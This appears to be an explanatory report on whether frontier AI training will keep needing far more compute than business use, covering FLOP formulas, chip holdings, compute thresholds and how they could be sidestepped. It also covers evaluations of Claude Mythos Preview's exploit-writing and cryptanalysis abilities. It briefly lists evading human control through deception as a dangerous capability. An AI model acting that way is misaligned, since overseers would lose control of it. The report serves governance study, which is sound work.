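# Will dangerous general AI keep needing far more computing power than ordinary business use?

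## The question and the terms it uses

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Building the most capable AI models takes far more compute than almost any business uses for AI in its ordinary work, and many proposals for governing AI depend on that difference. If only a few very large projects can produce a dangerous system, a government can supervise those projects and leave everyone else alone. But the difference may shrink as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Even if it persists, it may stop mattering because some developers publish finished models for anyone to download.

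### Compute, parameters and tokens

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, notes that people use "compute" to mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. The usual unit for the amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

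*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week at full speed, that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (1.9 with the decimal point moved twenty places to the right). At that rate, a single A100 would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why developers link thousands of chips together.

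A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer feeds the model text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction errors. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. Training compute, in its broad sense, covers all of these stages, though many published estimates count only pre-training. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. The parameters no longer change, but each token still requires arithmetic.

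### Counting the operations

Two short formulas give most of the figures that people quote. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2N operations. That is the whole cost of inference for one token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. For a training set of D tokens:

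$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Researchers still use the factor of 6; *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for studies of scaling, has the same breakdown into forward and backward passes. The factor is an approximation. As Kaplan and colleagues noted, it omits the operations a model spends relating each token to the earlier ones in view, which increase with the length of the text. For the standard architecture they studied, these operations add a fraction n/(12d) of the main term, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). They could ignore this addition because their texts ran to 1,024 tokens. For a model 10,000 wide, the omitted part would equal the main part at 120,000 tokens, so 2N can undercount badly when a model processes very long documents.

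DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published unusually full details, makes a good worked example. DeepSeek (2024) gave it 671 billion parameters but built it as a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only some parts of the model. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and these are the ones that do arithmetic. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

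$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula is an easy mistake, and it gives an answer eighteen times too high. (The inactive parameters do still take up memory, which matters to anyone who wants to run the model.)

DeepSeek's hardware records allow a rough check of the formula. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs commonly reach about that share. DeepSeek did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so the comparison is inexact, but it would have revealed a tenfold error in the formula. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour,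 the full training cost $5.576 million, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages after pre-training, took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler put the usual share for such stages at around 1% of pre-training, with 14% the highest they knew of for a general model.

Inference on the same model takes about 74 billion FLOP per token, or 7.4 × 10^13 for a thousand-token answer. Training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference takes 2N, so a model has to process three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on before inference has used as much compute as training. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. A company processing a billion tokens a day would take about 120 years to reach that total, while a chatbot with 100 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would take about six weeks.

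Training a model can take far more compute than one customer's use of it and still take much less than all customers' use combined. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference, even though a single training run takes far more than a single request. The claim that frontier training "uses far more compute than business" can therefore be true only if it compares one training project with one business.

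### Dangerous capability and ordinary use

A dangerous general capability is a broad ability sufficient to cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking, help with weapons, or the automation of AI research. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a similar list, which includes letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception.

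The definition covers only general models. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because a developer who builds a tool to find poisons knows what it is for, and more targeted law can deal with that. Narrow models can also be capable without much compute. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and they accept that controls on compute could not reliably reach a harmful model of that size. Anderljung and colleagues' definition does include a general model that somebody could fine-tune to specialise in making weapons.

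A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. The label keeps moving to newer models, but the ability to design pathogens stays as dangerous as when it first appeared, at least until defences improve.

Ordinary commercial compute is the computing power businesses use to run, adapt or train AI for routine purposes, outside frontier development. A bank might use it to screen payments for fraud, and a retailer might use it to answer customers with a rented chatbot. According to the formulas, a firm that fine-tunes a model with 37 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of its own documents performs about 2.2 × 10^18 operations. DeepSeek's pre-training run took about one and a half million times as many.

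### Why researchers proposed compute as a filter

The comparison became a policy matter in 2023 and 2024, when researchers were looking for a way to identify risky models early. Anderljung and colleagues wanted some rules to apply during a model's development, which required a test regulators could use before the model existed. The researchers found no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous, and training compute was the best proxy they had. It correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and developers already calculate it in advance because training runs are so expensive. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP, which then cost nearly $100 million or more, as a possible threshold, but made no definite recommendation. They also noted that the same amount of compute produces more capability each year, so models below a fixed threshold become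 more likely to be dangerous over time. One remedy they suggested was to lower the threshold by formula.

Sastry and colleagues added the practical argument that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and a supplier can withhold. They also pointed out that a handful of companies control key steps in making advanced chips.

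Heim and Koessler then gave the most careful account of what a compute threshold could and could not do. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error correlates with what the model can do, and what the model can do correlates with risk. All three correlations are loose, so compute is "an even cruder proxy" for risk than for capability. They therefore wanted regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to test, and to use the test results to decide most of what happens next. The European Union and the United States already had such thresholds when Heim and Koessler wrote, though a later president revoked the executive order behind the American one.

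The researcher Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that this overlooks the limited role they had given the threshold. They are partly right. A filter can tolerate a loose correlation between compute and risk if its mistakes only send harmless models for unnecessary tests. But even in that limited role, it fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold.

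One way to stay under a compute threshold is to train a model less and use more computing power when running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. Those numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the same survey of existing thresholds found that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference, the computing done when a model runs.

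### Three questions in one

The claim that dangerous AI will always need far more compute than business does contains at least three forecasts, and people often argue for one of them with evidence about another.

- **The gap.** Will the largest training runs stay far above what businesses use?
- **The origin.** Will the first system with a given dangerous capability come from one of those runs?
- **The reach.** Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, will it stay out of reach of ordinary budgets?

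The gap is a ratio that depends on how much the leading developers keep spending and how fast everyone else's use grows, not on how dangerous the AI is. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought the two kinds of compute were reasonably easy to tell apart, since no start-up or university laboratory could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. They warned that the distinction could become less clear, for instance if somebody trained large models on many linked gaming chips, either in one cluster or spread across many places. They called only the spread-out version technically infeasible at the time.

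Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the largest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first, because such capabilities probably require high performance and the largest spenders get the highest performance. The reasoning is sound as long as more compute keeps producing better models and the big developers also have the best methods. A small group that kept a much more efficient method to itself could get there first, even if the gap in computing power did not narrow.

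The reach concerns a fixed capability, which becomes harder to control over time. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed for a particular level of ability falls over the years, while the compute needed to be at the frontier rises. An organisation may come within reach by training its own model, or by getting hold of a finished one and only running it. Anderljung and colleagues stress that running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one.

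The answers could be yes, yes and no. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a case in which the largest spender reaches dangerous capability X first and already has the more dangerous capability Y by the time a smaller company reaches X. To use invented numbers, suppose the leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP this year and finds that it has capability X, which no smaller run could have produced. An ordinary business can afford 10^24 FLOP, now and later. The leader's runs grow tenfold every two years, and better methods cut the compute needed for X tenfold every two years. Four years later, the leader trains with 10^28 FLOP and discovers Y. Its compute advantage over the business has grown from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold, but X now takes only 10^24 FLOP, which the business can afford.

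The widening gap did not stop X from spreading. Supervising the largest runs is still useful because it gives warning, since both X and Y first appeared in those runs. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between discovery and spread a critical period, in which governments and leading developers can prepare defences. In the example it lasts four years. It would last two if methods improved twice as fast, and if the leader published its model for download, it would end for anyone with the hardware to run a copy.

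## How much computing power frontier training and ordinary business use take today

The jobs that people call "training an AI model" differ in FLOP by a factor of about two billion. At the small end, a firm might fine-tune a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of its own documents. This takes about 5 × 10^17 operations by the formula 6ND, and a single H100 could do it in about twenty minutes. A mid-sized company might pre-train its own model of the same size on a trillion tokens, which takes a hundred thousand times as many operations. The largest run with a published estimate produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

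| Training job | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 5 × 10^17 | 1/40,000,000 |
| Pre-training 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^22 | 1/400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 50 |

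The figures towards the bottom are less certain. DeepSeek and Meta, which made Llama, published enough information for anyone to calculate the figures for their models. OpenAI has not done so for GPT-4 or its successors, so those figures are outside estimates. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI compute. It is based mostly on public statements by Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

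GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how wide the error in training compute estimates can be. Epoch AI estimated from the hardware that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (both low ends) and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP (both high ends). This nearly fivefold range slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the chip count and the duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

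Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times count of "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations for GPT-6 Astra. The reported hardware is consistent with that count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). They were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations a second and would reach 10^27 in just under four months, a plausible length for a large run.

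Bigger runs may already be under way. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis was training seven models at once, two of them with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, as reported in 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Grok 5 had not come out by early December. Training FLOP can't be calculated from parameter counts alone, because it also depends on how many parameters are active for each token and how many tokens the developer uses.

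GPT-4's training run now looks small. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month. Using GPT-4 as the measure of a frontier run therefore underestimates today's gap between frontier training and ordinary business use by a factor of almost fifty.

### What a company can afford, and what a popular service uses

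Suppose a firm rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of peak, which is a decent result:

$$1{,}000 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

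The rental comes to 2.16 million chip-hours, or about $4.3 million at $2 an hour. Rental prices rose roughly 30% in early 2026, so it might now cost closer to $6 million. Those chip-hours provide almost as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 took, about a seventh of what GPT-4 took, and about a three-hundredth of what GPT-6 Astra took.

So a company nowhere near the frontier can afford a training run that would have been near it in early 2023. Few do this, because renting someone else's model is cheaper and usually gives a better result. A first attempt would also cost more than $4.3 million, because that figure excludes failed runs and preparatory experiments.

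Now take inference alone, for the chatbot service described earlier. Its 100 million users get through a trillion tokens a day on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at 74 billion operations per token:

$$(7.4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} \times 365 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP a year}$$

That is more than GPT-4's entire training used. If the service's chips also averaged 40% of peak, it would need about 2,200 H100s running around the clock. In practice it would need more, because chips usually average well below 40% when generating text.

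A trillion tokens a day is far more than one ordinary firm needs. A company that processes a billion tokens a day with the same model uses about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. About 740 such companies would use as much in a year as GPT-4's training did, and about 37,000 would match GPT-6 Astra's. Frontier training therefore takes far more computing power than any one customer uses, but not far more than all customers use combined.

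### Who uses the world's AI chips

Estimates of total use start from the number of chips, since nobody publishes a count of operations. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines by comparing a chip's advertised speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Here, a company "uses" the chips it has available for research, training or inference, even if they are idle or owned by another company. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies.

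Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip holdings and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
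| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip holdings and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

The figure for OpenAI is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power that each type of server draws, assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or also the cooling. Epoch AI gave a 10% chance that it includes cooling. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million chips.

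The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. The other evidence is mixed. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. On the other hand, a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests that the bill may be low because Anthropic's chips are cheaper, or because most of its growth came late in the year.

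Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's computing power by multiplying Google's total by the share in use and the share that goes to DeepMind's models. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, since new chips can wait months between delivery and first use. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. There is little direct evidence for the 35% and 57% figures, so the estimate's interval is wide enough to put DeepMind either well ahead of OpenAI or well behind it. The Meta estimate has the same weakness, and Epoch AI calls its assumption there "vibe-sy".

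SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its chips are mostly in two well-documented data centres. Even so, the figure in Epoch AI's documentation is now 635,000, up from 615,000 in the announcement.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed or were waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five developers would then have 38% or 51% of the total in operation. The true range is a little narrower, because slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Using slightly earlier numbers, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half.

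The remainder includes much business computing unrelated to frontier models. Meta uses large models to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. These recommender systems are so valuable to its advertising business that they took roughly half of its running chips. On Epoch AI's central figures, that is about 830,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI had for all its work. Google's cloud customers probably account for another million or so, although they include Anthropic, which trains frontier models. Epoch AI did not fully break down the rest, but suggested that it goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and work on image, video, biology and robotics models.

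A regulator who looked only for large concentrations of chips would therefore find Meta's advertising business before it found some frontier developers.

Chips counted as a frontier lab's also handle ordinary business use, such as the routine work of a bank that rents the lab's chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which drew on investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year. By 2025 OpenAI's split was roughly even. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, also based partly on projections, are $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

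Only a small part of the research half goes into the runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024, with the rest going to trial runs, basic research and generating training data. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of peak for a year, could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations, enough for roughly twenty training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

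OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Both companies have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, so frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably higher now than it was at the end of 2025. If that continues, they could use most of it, though much of that compute would still serve customers.

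### Whether training and business use need different machines

For the most part, training needs no special equipment that a government could watch while ignoring the rest. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists its users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, excerpted in Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 there while renting capacity to Anthropic. Either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice, so the same chips could go from answering customers' questions to training a model within months.

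The same is true of individual machines. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 chips with very fast links. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) credits those links for Nvidia's lead in inference. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to reach the parts of the model that will process it, and in a large service those parts are on different chips. An ordinary server connects eight chips at full speed and uses a slower network to reach the rest, while all 72 chips in the NVL72 can exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second each. Fast links used to be a fair sign that somebody was training a large model, but busy chatbot services now benefit from them too.

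Training and inference strain a chip differently. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from its memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can read a model with 37 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, about 90 times a second and produce 90 tokens. This uses about a third of one percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Operators use more of it by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Even then, memory and communication often set the limit. In Epoch AI's model of serving costs, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth makes text appear twice as fast, and network delays between chips are a major bottleneck.

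Some companies have designed chips around this problem. Groq's processor keeps parameters in a small, extremely fast memory on the chip. It generates text quickly, but each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, and training needs several times more memory per parameter than inference does, so even a warehouse full of these chips would be poorly suited to training a frontier model. If business use moved mainly to such chips, its computing power would become easier to distinguish from the computing power used for frontier training.

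General-purpose chips have so far been improving at inference too, which weakens the case for buying other kinds of chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference came largely from newer chips with better memory and links. Most of those chips can also be used to train models.

Gaming processors differ more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top card for home computers when it came out in 2022, does about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode normally used for training, a sixth of an H100's speed. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. On speed alone, about 39,000 of these cards could perform GPT-4's training operations in 90 days, and about two million could perform GPT-6 Astra's. But the 4090 lacks the direct chip-to-chip links of the data-centre models, so its owner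 would struggle to get near the 40% of peak speed that these estimates assume. Gaming cards are good for fine-tuning and running small models, but nobody has publicly used them for a frontier-scale run.

### Training across distant sites

Inference is easy to split between data centres because customers' questions are independent, so a company can answer one in Ohio and another in Finland. In training, all the chips update the same set of parameters, and Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes the data centre itself as becoming the computer. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change, and then the groups have to combine their results before they continue.

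DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about 54 days. Each step covered about 63 million tokens for most of the run, which makes roughly 235,000 steps of 20 seconds each. The model has 671 billion parameters, including inactive ones, and at two bytes each, one full set of changes to them is 1.3 trillion bytes. An ordinary internet connection of one gigabit a second would need about three hours to send that, so if two sites exchanged changes after every step, the run would take about 80 years.

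One remedy is for sites to exchange updates less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps and then shares only the overall change. Suppose two sites, each with DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, shared changes every 500 steps and compressed them to one byte per parameter. They would train for nearly three hours and then spend an hour and a half on the exchange, which is still slow but more workable.

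Two difficulties remain. First, every site must hold a complete copy of the model and the working data for training. By the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter, this takes nearly 11 trillion bytes, or the memory of about 134 H100s. A gaming computer therefore can't contribute unless the organisers also split the model between sites, which requires much more frequent communication. Second, the copies diverge between exchanges, so each operation improves the model somewhat less, and this inefficiency tends to grow with the number of sites.

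Publicly known training runs over the internet suggest that the method works but lags far behind frontier training. In late 2024 Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers on three continents trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s at a time. The training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, followed in March 2026. Participants who joined over the internet trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and its developers described the run as the largest of its kind up to then. By the same formula, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, one-fortieth as much as GPT-4 and about one two-thousandth as much as GPT-6 Astra. A firm with 1,000 rented H100s in one building could do the same work in two weeks.

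Large companies, by contrast, can lay or lease their own fibre between sites. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra, a frontier model of 2023, across several of its data centres. So Sastry and colleagues' 2024 judgement that spread-out training was infeasible applies best to volunteers with scattered chips and ordinary connections. For an organisation that already owns several large data centres, distance is an engineering problem. A regulator who measured each data centre separately could miss a training run that spanned several of them.

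## The scale at which dangerous capabilities have appeared

By late 2026, several AI models had shown abilities that could do serious harm. These cases help test whether such abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. They are weaker evidence than they look, though, because developers publish a lot about what their models can do but almost nothing about training compute.

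### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but gave access only to a limited group of partners, mainly because the model was skilled at hacking.

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software (a vulnerability) and then write code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed (an exploit). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model could do both. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. The thousand runs that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

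The improvement at writing exploits was larger. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. Anthropic also graded the crashes each model could cause in open-source programs on a scale from one to five, where five means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 got above level two once in about 7,000 runs, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to write an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

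Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these capabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work, so other developers who improve their models' programming should expect the same side effect.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for its restricted release. They were most worried that it could build the pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

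Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, so outside tests matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over earlier ones and found the clearest improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

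Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not show a similar jump in finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on them. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A start-up called AISLE reported that some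 small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so AISLE's result doesn't show that small models match Mythos Preview, but it does leave exploit-writing as the main evidence for a link between scale and hacking.

### How much compute was behind it

Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute of Mythos Preview. The model's system card describes the training data in general terms but gives no figure in FLOP. In 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison, that another of its models, Sonnet 3.7, would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

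Outsiders have tried to infer the size of Mythos Preview from its price, which was about five times that of Opus 4.6. If it has five times as many active parameters, then by the formula 6ND its training took five times as much compute as Opus 4.6's with the same amount of text, or 25 times as much if Anthropic increased the text in proportion. The estimate is shaky because a company can also charge more for a better product, and the training compute for Opus 4.6 is unknown.

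Two commentators nevertheless think size explains much of the jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't sustain. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model is on trend given its greater size. In the system card, Anthropic instead credited the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. The explanations are compatible, since the research may have made a larger model worth training. But if better methods produced most of the gains, another developer who learned them could get the same hacking skill from a smaller training run.

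The history of Mythos Preview gives some reason to think that training methods matter. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. The two versions probably shared the same pre-training. If so, later training made most of the difference, and a regulator who counted only pre-training operations would have recorded nearly the same figure for both.

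Comparing companies helps a little, because their chip totals are better documented than their training runs. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had more chips than Anthropic, and Meta's AI laboratory probably had somewhat fewer. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks by the security company Irregular, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero. The comparison with Muse Spark is more informative, because it came out at about the same time as Mythos Preview, while Gemini 3 Pro was several months older.

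So a large stock of chips was not enough to produce the capability, though it may have been necessary. Both models that Epoch AI placed ahead of the trend came from companies with more than a million H100-equivalents, and there is no public case of a small developer reaching it first. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the few companies with the most computing power reach dangerous hacking skill before anyone else. Nobody outside those companies can check whether the largest single training run is the first to produce this skill.

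### The HAWK attack and its running cost

The cost of running Mythos Preview is public for one dangerous-looking task, its work on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and in July 2026 it was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without breaking it.

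HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme, so the discovery put no real systems at risk.

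The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management.

A related result helps convert that price into compute. In the same work, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, for a similar price and about a billion tokens of output. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so assume a trillion active parameters:

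$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{9} = 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The model also had to read text as it worked. Even if this raised the total tenfold, the project would have taken less than a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

An ordinary company could afford that, but it would also have needed access to the model, and the compute used to train the model is still unknown. HAWK is therefore good evidence that using a dangerous capability can be cheap, but it doesn't show how small a training run could produce one. While only Anthropic had the model, it could decide who used it this way. That control weakens once models of similar ability can be downloaded.

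### Biology: thresholds and a trial with novices

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of new weapons from Mythos Preview to be low even under a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. In the June system card for the next model, Mythos 5, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called that last judgment "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

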